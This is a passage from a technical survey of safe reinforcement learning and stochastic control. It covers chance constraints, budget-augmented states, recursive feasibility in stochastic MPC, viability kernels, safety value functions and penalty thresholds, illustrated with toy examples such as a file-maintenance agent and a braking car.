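Algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes work with expected costs, so a limit on the probability of failure has to be expressed as a limit on an expected cost. Assigning a cost of 1 to every step in a hazardous state does not quite work, because it can count one failure several times. A robot that enters a hazardous area in one episode out of 100, and then stays there for ten steps, has an expected cost of 0.1 but a failure probability of only 0.01. Limiting the expected number of hazardous steps also limits the failure probability, but more strictly than the designer intended.

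Chow and colleagues solve this by adding a flag to the state. The flag starts at 1 and changes to 0 for good after the first visit to a hazardous state. The agent incurs a cost of 1 in a hazardous state only if the flag is still 1. The total cost of an episode is 1 if the agent entered a hazardous state and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of failure. The linear programs and Lagrangian methods for average costs can then handle the limit without modification.

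The translated constraint also has the weaknesses of a limit on average cost. As in Haviv's example, what the agent may do in one branch depends on the risks in branches it did not take.

The main method in Chow and colleagues' paper gives each state $s$ an allowance $L(s)$, with $L(s_0) \le d_0$ at the start. An action is acceptable if its immediate cost plus the expected allowance of the next state is no more than the current state's allowance. A policy that uses only acceptable actions then has an expected cost of at most $L(s)$ from every state $s$. Control theorists call such an $L$ a Lyapunov function.

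This is a kind of every-state guarantee, but its value depends on how large the allowances are. In the file-maintenance example with a limit of 1%, the following allowances satisfy the rules.

| State | Start | Normal | Elevated | Queued | Lost | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At Start, the expected allowance of the next state is $0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$, which is within the limit. Carrying on in Elevated gives $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$, which is within that state's allowance of 0.5. The careless policy is therefore acceptable. If the designer lowered Elevated's allowance to 0.01, the agent would have to revoke its permissions.

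Chow and colleagues look for large allowances because these leave more policies to choose from. They begin with a policy known to be safe and use a linear program to add as much extra allowance as the limit at the start permits. They show that the program puts all of the extra allowance on the state that the safe policy visits least often. The amount is the unused part of the limit divided by the expected number of visits to that state. Starting from the careful policy, that state is Elevated and the amount is $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$. The program therefore gives the agent exactly as much freedom as the $\delta/p$ bound allows. They also work out an alternative that gives every state the same extra allowance, which avoids concentrating the risk in one rare state.

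### Carrying a budget in the state

Many harms come in amounts, such as money spent or files lost, and the right action can depend on how much harm the agent has already done. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining safety budget to the state. The budget $z$ starts at the limit $d$, and after each step with safety cost $l(s_t,a_t)$ it becomes

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_l}.$$

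Dividing by the discount factor $\gamma_l$ accounts for later costs counting for less, so the same budget covers more of them. The agent incurs the ordinary costs of its task while the budget is zero or more, and a large penalty at every step once the budget is negative.

Sootla and colleagues want the agent to stay within the budget with probability one, because they think a probability of 0.99 may not be enough for tasks such as landing a plane. Their theory therefore uses an infinite penalty. In practice the penalty is a large finite number, so a trained agent only approximates the guarantee.

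Putting the budget in the state restores Bellman's principle, because the best action then depends only on the current situation and the remaining budget. This budget depends only on harm the agent has done, unlike the residual slack in Haviv's example, which depended on outcomes that could have happened but did not. Sootla and colleagues also train agents with randomly chosen starting budgets, so that one policy learns to act with a range of budgets, including the small ones that remain after bad luck.

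The method gives the agent no guidance once it has exceeded its budget. The budget then stays negative whatever the agent does, so the penalty is the same whether the agent stops or causes more damage. A designer who wants the agent to limit further damage has to make the penalty grow with the damage, or add a second budget that applies once the first is exceeded.

Lu and Yi combine a budget with a tolerated probability of exceeding it. They calculate the probability $q^\pi(s,b,h)$ that an agent in state $s$ at step $h$, with budget $b$ left, will eventually overspend. At the final step this is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Earlier values follow from later ones:

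$$q^\pi(s,b,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q^\pi(s',b',h+1),$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy takes and $b'$ is the budget left after it. To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each cost up, so that rounding errors can only make a policy look more dangerous than it is.

An agent that learns by experience does not know the transition probabilities $P$. Lu and Yi estimate them from samples of each action in each state, and at every step of the calculation they use the worst probabilities that are still consistent with the samples. If a policy's calculated risk is within the limit, its true risk is within the limit too, with high confidence. This conclusion covers all the policies at once, including one that the algorithm picks after seeing the data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and when each action has only a few possible outcomes, the number of samples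 required for each action in each state is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3} + \frac{1}{\rho^2(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward, and $\rho$ is the safety margin of the policy used for comparison. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi prove that no learner of this type can learn with substantially fewer samples. The part of the formula that concerns reward is the same as for an agent without a safety constraint, so a chance constraint need not increase the number of samples needed to learn to earn reward. Computing the best policy from the samples may still be hard, and the theory assumes a planner that can do it.

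Lu and Yi's table contains a failure probability for every state and every remaining budget, which is the information an every-state guarantee needs, but their constraint limits only the average over the starting distribution. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint even if its failure probability is close to 1 in a state it rarely reaches. The same samples also give valid upper bounds for the other entries in the table, so a designer could limit those entries too, provided some policy can meet the extra limits.

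Simulation is a simpler way to check a chance constraint. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training method simulates many trajectories, sorts them by how close each came to violating a requirement, and checks the trajectory at the chosen quantile. With 1,000 trajectories and a limit of 1%, at most ten may violate the requirement. This works for any distribution of disturbances, but rare states still have little influence on the result. The careless policy would fail in about eight of 1,000 simulated jobs, so it would probably pass the check. A situation that arises once in 10,000 jobs would be missing from a sample of 1,000 about nine times out of ten.

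### Requiring the limit in every state

An alternative is to apply the same limit in every state where it can be met. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the agent to take the best-performing action that keeps its failure probability within a threshold, or the least unsafe action if none does. They also want the agent to take the same action whenever it is in a given state, so that people can explain its behaviour. They found that an ordinary learning algorithm may never settle on a solution.

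Their example is a corridor with failure at the left end, the goal at the right end, and two states between them, $s^1$ and $s^2$. In $s^1$, next to failure, the agent chooses left or right, then moves that way with probability 70% and the opposite way otherwise. In $s^2$ it has no choice. It reaches the goal with probability 30% and otherwise returns to $s^1$. Each step reduces the reward by one, so the agent maximizes its reward by ending the episode quickly, and the quickest way is to go left into failure. The threshold for the failure probability is 0.85.

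| Plan in $s^1$ | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Always right | 0.59 |
| Right now, left on later visits | 0.73 |
| Left now, right on later visits | 0.82 |
| Always left | 0.89 |

Suppose the algorithm begins with the policy of always going right. It calculates that going left now and right on later visits would end the episode sooner, with a failure probability of 0.82, which is within the threshold. It therefore changes the action in $s^1$ to left. But the policy must take the same action on every visit, so the agent now always goes left, and its failure probability is 0.89. This exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm changes the action back to right. It then calculates 0.82 for going left, as before, and the cycle repeats forever.

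An agent that replans on each visit to $s^1$ has a similar problem. Each time, it plans to go left now and right later, which has a failure probability of 0.82 and is within the threshold. On the next visit it makes the same plan again, so it always goes left and never gets to the safer part. Its actual failure probability is therefore 0.89.

Lee and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that keeps a record of which actions have failed the test. Once it finds that always going left is too dangerous, it excludes left from then on, even when a later calculation gives 0.82. In the corridor, the algorithm settles on right from the third round. This amounts to Strotz's second response to time inconsistency, which is to choose the best of the plans that the later self will carry out.

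Permanently excluding an action is harmful if the decision rests on a poor early estimate. In the practical version, the algorithm therefore calculates the chance of failure within one step, then two steps, and so on up to a chosen horizon, and an action remains available only if it passes at every horizon. The process has a reliable starting point because the one-step chance does not depend on what the agent does later. The set of available actions can only shrink, so it must eventually stop changing. On a larger grid with a cliff, ordinary value iteration with thresholds around 0.8 kept switching between policies and wrongly estimated that the current policy was safe. The new method stopped switching and stayed within the threshold. However, it may exclude an action that would have been acceptable under the final policy.

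Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, use a softer rule. They estimate the probability of staying safe from the current state and constrain how each action changes it. If the target is 99% and the current probability is 95%, the agent must choose an action that raises the expected probability after the next step to at least 99%. If the current probability is above the target, the agent may let it fall toward the target while pursuing its task. Chen and colleagues report a 30% higher success rate and 65% fewer safety violations than with existing methods in tests with real robots. No rule of this kind can help in a state such as Queued, where no action raises the probability of staying safe.

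### Why random disturbances force a concession

In model predictive control, a controller measures the state, plans the next several steps, carries out only the first, and then repeats the process. Engineers want the planning problem to be recursively feasible, which means that if it has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step. Otherwise the controller may at some point have no plan to follow. Stochastic model predictive control accounts for random disturbances and uses chance constraints, which limit the probability of violating a requirement. Researchers disagree about whether this probability should be calculated from the initial state or from the state just measured.

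A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a quantity $x$ changes according to

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k,$$

where the controller can choose any push $u_k$ between −1 and 1, and $w_k$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At each step, the controller must choose a push that gives $x_{k+1}$ at least a 90% chance of being 5 or less. The noise is below 1.28 with probability 90%, so the controller can do this only if $x_k - 1 + 1.28 \le 5$, that is, if $x_k$ is at most 4.72. If $x_k$ is exactly 4.72, the controller can meet the constraint now by pushing as hard as it can. There is nevertheless a 16% chance that $x$ will be above 4.72 at the next step, and then the planning problem will have no solution. If the controller measures $x = 6$, for instance, the best available push gives only a 50% chance of getting back to 5 or less.

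This happens because normally distributed noise is unbounded, so a disturbance of any size is possible. If the noise could never exceed 1, then once $x$ was at or below 5, a full push would keep it there forever. When noise is unbounded and the controller's actions are limited, the controller will sooner or later measure a state from which it can't meet the original constraint. The designer then has to calculate the probabilities from a state other than the measured one, loosen the constraint, or accept that the controller will sometimes have no valid plan. Knaup and Tsiotras (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, reviewed existing results for unbounded noise and found that all of them relaxed either the state from which planning begins or the safety constraints. Their own method, for systems whose dynamics change over time,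 plans from the predicted distribution of states instead of the latest measurement.

### Promises that refer to the initial state

Hewing and colleagues calculate every probability from the initial state $x(0)$. Their requirement is that

$$\Pr(x(k) \in \mathcal{X} \mid x(0)) \ge p_x$$

at each step $k$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of acceptable states. If $p_x$ is 90%, then up to 10% of runs may be outside $\mathcal{X}$ at any given step. In the small example, a run that has reached $x = 6$ is simply one of those runs.

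The controller keeps track of a nominal state, the state the system would be in without the latest disturbances. It applies the constraints to this nominal state, with a margin large enough to cover the gap between the nominal and actual states with the required probability. At each step, the nominal state moves to where the previous plan predicted, regardless of the new measurement. A disturbance therefore cannot make the constraints impossible to satisfy, so a problem that has a solution at the start has one at every later step.

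The measurement still affects the controller's actions. It enters the cost that the controller minimises when planning, and the controller also adds a correction proportional to the gap between the actual and nominal states. Hewing and colleagues call this indirect feedback because the measurement influences the plan without changing the constraints.

Leaving the measurement out of the constraints avoids a practical problem. A controller can keep enough of its runs within the limits overall even though the forecast from one unlucky run is bad. Requiring every such forecast to meet the limit can make the controller overly cautious and often leaves it without a solution. Schlüter and Allgöwer (2023), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation*, explain that a new measurement narrows the set of possible trajectories, and that violations may be more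 common among those that remain than in the full set. The $\delta/p$ bound describes the same effect.

Later methods make more use of the measurement. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint*, let the controller begin its plan anywhere on the line between the predicted state $z$ and the measured state $x$:

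$$z_0 = (1-\lambda)\,z + \lambda\,x, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The controller chooses $\lambda$ along with the plan. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the nominal state of Hewing and colleagues' method, which is always available as a fallback, and setting it to 1 uses the measurement in full. An older approach switches between these two values.

Moving the start of the plan towards the measurement shrinks the gap between them. Köhler and Zeilinger prove that the original step limits therefore still hold if the noise is symmetric with a single peak, as normally distributed noise is, and the margins are also symmetric. Hewing and colleagues' method does not require this assumption about the noise. In both cases, the probabilities still refer to the initial state.

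Schlüter and Allgöwer also adjust the margin. When the plan begins close to the measurement, the starting point is less uncertain, so the controller can use a smaller margin and run the system closer to its limits. This improved performance over earlier methods in a simulated power converter. For normally distributed noise, they also prove that the guarantee on the chance constraints starts afresh whenever the controller begins its plan exactly at the measurement, which is closer to an every-state guarantee. After a large disturbance, however, the controller may be unable to plan from the measurement, in which case the most recent guarantee dates from before the disturbance.

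### The flat-tyre objection

Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object to all methods that replace the measured state with a predicted one. A driver may have had good reason at the start of a journey to think a puncture unlikely, but this assurance is useless once the tyre is flat and the driver has to deal with the car as it is. They also find it absurd that a controller could reject a state as infeasible at the start of a run but accept the same state later by planning from a predicted state instead.

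They therefore calculate all probabilities from the measured state $x_k$ and loosen the constraints when necessary:

$$\Pr(x_{k+\ell} \in \gamma\,\mathcal{X} \mid x_k) \ge 1-\varepsilon, \qquad \gamma \ge 1.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a factor by which the controller may enlarge the acceptable set (not a discount factor). A heavy penalty on $\gamma$ keeps the enlargement small. In the small example, a controller that measures $x = 6$ and pushes as hard as it can has a 90% chance of bringing $x$ to 6.28 or less, so it would raise the limit from 5 to 6.28. It could instead keep the limit at 5 and lower the promised probability to 50%. Fiacchini and colleagues describe both options and prove that under certain conditions the expected value of $\gamma$ returns to 1 over time.

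They tested the method on a simulated object whose position and speed each had to stay between −40 and 40. When the object started well inside the region where both methods work, their controller and an initial-state controller had almost the same average cost over 1,000 runs, 2,951 and 2,956. When it started close to the edge of that region, their controller's average cost was 8,584 and the other's was 11,085. From position −40 and speed 40, the initial-state controller had no solution, while theirs brought the object back.

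This last result required Fiacchini and colleagues' controller to break the limit on how hard it could push, which it did when its first push had no bound. A strict bound on that push kept the controller within the limit, but it then took longer to bring the object back, and its average cost rose from 9,999 to 15,460.

The flat-tyre objection holds for the guarantee but less so for the controller's behaviour. Hewing and colleagues' controller responds to a puncture, because the measurement affects both its cost and its correction, but it has no guarantee about the rest of the journey given the puncture. It can also make sense for the controller to accept a state later that it would reject at the start. A limit from the initial state applies to the proportion of runs that are in trouble, and a run that begins in trouble uses up that allowance at once. This is the right way to count if the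 operator of 1,000 vehicles has promised that no more than 10% will be outside their limits at any time.

A passenger in one of those vehicles needs a probability that takes the puncture into account. Fiacchini and colleagues' method always provides one, but it is less useful the more the controller has to loosen the limit. Their result about $\gamma$ concerns its expected value and does not cap it in any particular run. In the small example, the intended limit on $x$ is 5. If a very large disturbance took $x$ to 20, the controller could still correctly guarantee a 90% probability that $x$ would be at most 20.28 at the next step.

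## The states from which failure can still be avoided

When a controller measures a state from which no available action can meet its limits, it has to loosen them. Viability theory can identify such states in advance. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed it to study systems that must stay within given bounds. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

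In 1942 Mitio Nagumo studied systems that move continuously, with a velocity that depends only on the current state. He proved that such a system can start anywhere in a closed set and stay inside it exactly when the velocity never points out of the set at its edge. Aubin extended the condition to controlled systems, where at each point on the edge at least one available action must keep the system from leaving. For the car in the emergency-braking example, which can brake at no more than 5 m/s², the edge of the kernel is $d = v^2/10$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall in metres and $v$ the speed in m/s. Full braking keeps the car on this edge until it stops at the wall, and weaker braking takes it out of the kernel.

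### Why avoiding immediate failure is too weak

A simpler rule, never to take an action that causes failure at the next step, can let the car reach a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, needs 40 metres to stop, and chooses once a second whether to brake. The rule allows it to coast for a second because it would still be 30 metres from the wall, but it could then no longer stop in time. The rule allows another second of coasting, which leaves the car 10 metres away. It forbids coasting at that point, but full braking would also end in a crash within the second.

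In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) therefore distinguish actions that avoid immediate failure from viable state-action pairs, which lead to a state in the kernel. A policy that is safe from every viable state can use only viable pairs. In the file-maintenance example, revoking the permissions is viable. Carrying on in Elevated avoids immediate failure but is not viable, because it can lead to Queued.

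How much the distinction matters depends on the system. Heim and Spröwitz computed both sets for two simple models of running, in which a body bounces on a springy leg and the controller chooses the leg's landing angle. On a grid of 800 by 800 states and actions, the two sets were equal or almost equal except in unusual cases. This is probably because each action lasts for a whole stride, so a bad choice usually ends in a fall before the controller can choose again. The models had the same viable states, but the one with a nonlinear spring had many more viable actions, which makes a safe controller easier to design.

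### Working backward from failure

To compute the kernel, start with $K_0$, the set of all states that have not failed. Then repeatedly remove any state that has no action certain to lead to a state still in the set:

$$K_{k+1} = \{s \in K_k : P(K_k \mid s,a) = 1 \text{ for some action } a\}.$$

The set $K_k$ contains the states from which some policy is certain to avoid failure for the next $k$ steps. As $k$ increases, $K_k$ can only lose states. If the number of states is finite, it eventually stops losing them, and the remaining set is the kernel. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that $K_k$ also converges to the kernel in continuous state spaces if the set of safe states is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action.

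For the file-maintenance agent, the process takes two rounds.

| Round | State removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up $K_0$ | Lost | It is the failure state |
| 1 | Queued | Its only transition leads to Lost |
| 2 | None | Elevated can revoke its permissions and return to Normal |

The kernel is therefore Start, Normal, Elevated and Done. Carrying on in Elevated fails the test in round 2, because it leads to Queued 40% of the time. Elevated stays in the kernel because a state needs only one action that passes.

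Without randomness, every state outside the kernel leads to failure in finite time, but with randomness, a state can be outside the kernel only because no policy can reduce its risk to zero. If revoking the permissions fails one time in 100 and leaves no safe option, both Elevated and Start are no longer in the kernel. It would still be misleading to call Start doomed, because a careful agent would complete 9,998 jobs in 10,000 without losing files.

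*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the kernel with a spaceship hovering above the ground. The ship has five possible states, from 1, the highest, to 5, where it has crashed. At each step it can fall freely or fire its thrusters at one of two strengths, and gravity is stronger near the ground. State 5 is the failure set. In state 4 every action leads to a crash, so the first round removes that state. State 3 has exactly one action that avoids failure, so the second round removes nothing, and the kernel is states 1, 2 and 3.

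From state 3 the ship can never return to states 1 and 2, and the one action that prevents a crash holds it in state 3. The ship can therefore avoid crashing only by staying there. A state is viable if the agent can avoid failure from it, even if the agent can't finish its task. A file-maintenance agent that stopped and waited forever would also be safe in this sense. If the ship has to be able to climb again, the designer can add state 3 to the failure set and repeat the calculation.

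Heim and colleagues also count the viable actions in each state. State 3 has only one, and any other action there is fatal. A higher count leaves more room for error. They conclude that an agent can stay indefinitely in states whose count is above a chosen level, but this does not follow from the definition, because a state may have three viable actions that all lead to a state with only one.

### Disturbances and chance

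The robust version of the kernel allows for disturbances by assuming the worst. After the agent chooses an action $a$, an imaginary opponent chooses a disturbance $w$ from a class $D$, and the next state is $f(s,a,w)$. Each round keeps a state only if

$$\text{some action } a \text{ gives } f(s,a,w) \in K_k \text{ for every } w \in D.$$

The agent can avoid failure from any state in the resulting set, often called the discriminating kernel, whatever disturbance the opponent chooses from the class. The designer doesn't need to know how likely each disturbance is.

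A single extra disturbance can remove most of the kernel. In the file-maintenance example, a disturbance that moves the agent from Normal to Elevated removes nothing. But suppose a disturbance can also move it from Normal straight to Queued. The first round removes Queued, the second removes Normal, and the third removes Start and Elevated, because neither has a safe way to avoid Normal. Only Done is left, so the agent can guarantee zero losses only on jobs it has already finished. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) recommends a limit on risk instead when the robust kernel is empty.

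Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, define a kernel with such a limit. It contains each state from which some policy has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of avoiding failure for the next $T$ steps. They use a finite $T$ because the noise in their systems is unbounded, which prevents them from making claims about an infinite future. To find this set when the transition probabilities are known, let $q_k(s)$ be the highest achievable probability of avoiding failure for $k$ steps. It is 0 in every failed state. In every other state, $q_0(s)=1$ and

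$$q_k(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q_{k-1}(s').$$

A state belongs to the kernel if $q_T(s) \ge 1-\delta$. If revoking permissions fails 1% of the time and $T$ is long enough for the loss to occur, Elevated is in the kernel for $\delta = 1\%$ but not for $\delta = 0.5\%$.

An agent in the ordinary kernel can always stay there, but an agent in a kernel defined by probability can leave it by chance. Even if it stays inside, its total risk can keep growing, as with any limit on the risk from the current state. However, a probabilistic kernel is less likely to be too small to be useful. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) points out that in a random environment, even the best policy may have some chance of failing from a large part of the state space. The paper's method therefore estimates the probability of a future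 violation from each state instead of classifying states as safe or unsafe.

### How close the agent must come to failure

The kernel divides states into two groups but does not show how much room an agent has left. The safety value function does. Let $g(s)$ be the distance from state $s$ to the failure set, with a negative sign if the state is already inside it. In a system without randomness, define

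$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} g(s_t).$$

This is the smallest distance to failure on the best available trajectory. If touching the edge of the failure set does not count as failure, the kernel consists of the states where $V(s) \ge 0$. The closest approach happens either now or later, which gives the recursion

$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$.

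For the braking car, $V = d - v^2/10$. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, $V$ is 10, since the car can stop 10 metres short of the wall. After a second of full braking, the car is 32.5 metres away at 15 m/s, and $V$ is still 10. After a second of coasting instead, $V$ is −10, because the car would need another 10 metres to stop.

In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prefer this function to a limit on expected total cost, because such a limit applies to a whole trajectory and can still allow danger at a single moment. For example, a car can keep a safe average distance from other vehicles and still hit one of them.

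The recursion alone does not determine $V$. For example, if $g$ is never below −1,000, the constant function −1,000 also satisfies it. Starting from $V_0 = g$ and applying the recursion repeatedly avoids this problem, and the states where $V_k \ge 0$ are exactly the set $K_k$ from the backward iteration. In continuous time, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability methods compute $V$ by solving a differential equation, usually on a grid. Methods that learn $V$ from experience often add a discount factor, which gives the recursion a single solution but can move the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

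### From a safe set to a condition on each action

A control barrier function turns a safe set into a test that the agent can apply to each action. The function $h$ is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. If $\dot h(s,a)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when the agent takes action $a$, the usual condition is

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha\,h(s), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The agent may approach the edge, but it must approach more slowly the closer it gets. As long as some action always satisfies this condition, the agent never crosses the edge.

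The car can use its stopping margin, $h = d - v^2/10$. If it brakes at $b$ m/s², then $\dot h = v(b/5 - 1)$, and the condition becomes

$$b \ge 5\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the car does not have to brake at 60 metres from the wall. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. A controller with another goal can choose freely among the actions that satisfy the condition, so such conditions are useful in safety filters.

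A suitable $h$ is hard to find. The distance to the wall would not work on its own, because braking changes the car's speed first and its distance only afterwards. Massiani and colleagues note that designers usually choose a set smaller than the full kernel, but that an agent may be unable to stay within such a set even if every state in it is viable. According to Ganai and colleagues, no systematic method exists for finding barrier functions for general nonlinear systems, and the ones people find tend to be overly cautious.

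### Training with a constraint in every state

Yu and colleagues build the safety value function into reinforcement learning. They maximise expected reward but require a policy to be safe from every starting state in the kernel. This sets a separate constraint for each state, so the single multiplier $\lambda$ of the Lagrangian method becomes a function $\lambda(s)$, which a neural network learns. No policy can satisfy the constraint from a start outside the kernel, so $\lambda(s)$ rises to its maximum there and the agent focuses on minimising its worst violation.

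The starting distribution still matters, but in theory only through which states it includes, not how often training begins in each. Yu and colleagues prove that if the possible starting states cover the entire kernel, every policy that satisfies the constraints is safe when started from any state in it. In practice, a learner may still handle rare starting states badly because it has seldom trained from them.

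In one test, a simulated drone had to follow a point around a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5, although parts of the circle lay outside these limits. The policy trained by Yu and colleagues' method stayed within the limits and followed the circle closely where it could. A policy trained with a barrier function also stayed within the limits, but flew only horizontally. Two other policies, one trained with a limit on average cost and one with a fixed penalty, earned more reward by flying outside the limits.

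Yu and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the trained policy. During training, the agent explores the edge of the safe region and therefore commits more violations early on. The theory also assumes an environment without randomness. Ganai and colleagues point out that an agent outside the kernel can commit any number of small violations without increasing the largest one. Outside the kernel, they instead minimise the discounted total cost, which under certain conditions also leads the agent back in whenever it can return. In a simulation where a robot had to press buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than Ganai and colleagues' method but committed over three times as many violations.

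### When a large penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues show that a designer can sometimes replace explicit constraints with a penalty on failure. They study deterministic systems in which an agent that leaves the kernel fails within a fixed time $T_f$. Every such system has a finite threshold $p^*$. If the penalty exceeds $p^*$, every optimal policy is safe from every viable state and earns as much reward as a safe policy can.

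The penalty has to make leaving the kernel worse than staying. This is harder when failure comes long after the decision that caused it, because discounting reduces the penalty in the meantime. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses one unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end of a shelf. If it drives off the near edge, it gains one unit per second while falling and then breaks. The shelf is 1 unit long, the robot moves at 0.2 units per second, and rewards shrink by a factor of $e$ every second. Their formula gives

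$$p^* = (2 - e^{-5})\,e^{T_f} - 1.$$

The penalty must exceed 4.4 for a fall that lasts one second, 39 for three seconds and 295 for five.

If the penalty is above the threshold, an agent that starts in the kernel and follows an optimal policy never incurs it. The agent then faces an ordinary unconstrained problem in which only viable actions are available. This restores Bellman's principle, so, unlike in Haviv's example, the best policy does not depend on the starting distribution.

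Ray and colleagues object to penalties because nobody knows the right size beforehand. This objection is somewhat weaker when the aim is zero failures, because in theory any large enough penalty works. However, the formula for how large is enough requires quantities that designers often do not know, and a very large penalty can hinder exploration or make the calculation numerically unstable. The penalty needed also depends on how reward is given. In a simulated satellite task, any positive penalty was enough when the agent earned reward only at the target orbit. When it earned reward for being near the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111 times as large as the reward.

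Randomness can raise the threshold further. Suppose that, without discounting, carrying on in Elevated earns the file-maintenance agent one more unit of reward than revoking its permissions. Since carrying on loses the files 40% of the time, the penalty must exceed $1/0.4 = 2.5$. If the chance of loss were 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000.

Penalties work less well when the designer allows some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with a safe action that earns nothing and a risky action that earns one unit of reward and then leads to failure. With their discount factor and risk limit, the best policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. This policy is optimal under a penalty only if the penalty is exactly 10, but then every other mixture of the two actions is equally good, including always failing. With a lower penalty, always failing is the only optimal policy, and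 with a higher one, the optimal policy never takes the risky action.

### Keeping more safe actions available

An optimal policy may follow the edge of the kernel, where one wrong action makes failure unavoidable. Massiani and colleagues (2025) investigate whether entropy regularisation can keep an agent further from that edge. This common technique adds a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably, scaled by a parameter called the temperature. In a state with $n$ viable actions, a policy restricted to those actions can have an entropy of at most $\ln n$. The limit is 1.39 with four viable actions and 0 with only one, so the bonus encourages the agent to avoid states with few viable actions.

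The optimal policy under both the bonus and a penalty gives every action some probability, including fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. However, Massiani and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, the policy's most likely action in each viable state is safe. A designer can therefore train the random policy and deploy a version that always takes the most likely action.

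Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 90° of upright. The reward drew it towards an angle of 40°, where its motor was too weak to hold it. They trained the policies without external disturbances, then tested them with random noise added to each action. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and tolerated more noise. Higher temperatures also made a simulated hopping robot more robust, though it moved more slowly and some policies simply stood still. With a fixed penalty, too high a temperature makes failure more likely because the entropy bonus eventually outweighs the penalty. The experiments support a link between entropy and robustness, but Massiani and colleagues do not prove how much noise a policy can withstand.

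### Learning the kernel from stored data

Learning by trial and error which states are safe involves failures. Heim and colleagues' method estimates the number of viable actions from experience and uses the estimate to avoid dangerous ones. About 8% of its trials still ended in failure, both in 250 samples with a version of the spaceship and in 500 with a running robot. They recommend the method only where failures are damaging but not critical.

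Wang and Zhang avoid further trials by running the backward iteration on recorded data. In each round, they label a recorded transition as a success if it involved no violation and led to a state that survived the previous round. A neural network then estimates the probability of success from each state, and the method keeps states where this is at least 10%. The threshold is low because the recorded actions may be mostly bad, and one good action is enough to make a state viable. Wrongly removing a state is also worse than wrongly keeping one, since a removed state cannot return and its loss may lead to the removal of others. The method therefore always keeps a state if the agent stayed safe for the required number of steps after it in the recorded data.

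The labels are always 0 or 1, however many rounds the method runs. Discounted values, by contrast, shrink towards zero for distant failures, so a small error in the network's output can change a state's classification.

Wang and Zhang compared their method with an accurate numerical solution for a simulated car that moves at constant speed, has limited steering and must avoid a round obstacle. They used 200,000 recorded transitions. Of the two rival methods, FVI uses the car's known equations of motion, while FISOR learns discounted values from the same transitions.

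| Method | Overlap with the true kernel | Unsafe states accepted | Viable states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang's | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

Overlap weights both kinds of error equally, but accepting an unsafe state is worse for safety than rejecting a viable one. FISOR accepted no unsafe states and rejected about one viable state in 18. Wang and Zhang's method rejected far fewer viable states but accepted about one unsafe state in 240.

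The method was also tested on 17 robot and driving tasks, with the learned kernel checking each action of a policy that imitated good recordings. The policy's average cost was within the limit on every task, at about 4% of the limit on the robot tasks and 3% on the driving tasks. One rival method earned more reward on the driving tasks, 0.71 against 0.58 on a normalised scale, but exceeded the cost limit on average. These results are averages over 60 episodes per task, so they show how the policies perform from ordinary starts. Only the test with the simulated car checked whether individual states were classified correctly.

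Wang and Zhang prove that the learned set contains no unsafe states if transitions are not random and the network's errors are small enough. The set can still omit viable states if the recordings rarely show a safe way to continue from them. If transitions are random, the set can also include unsafe states. Suppose the file-maintenance agent's logs contain only careless behaviour. Carrying on from Elevated leads safely to Done 60% of the time, above the 10% threshold, so the method would keep Elevated even though the logs contain no safe action there. A second network scores individual actions, and carrying on should still be rejected because its score should fall below the required 0.99.

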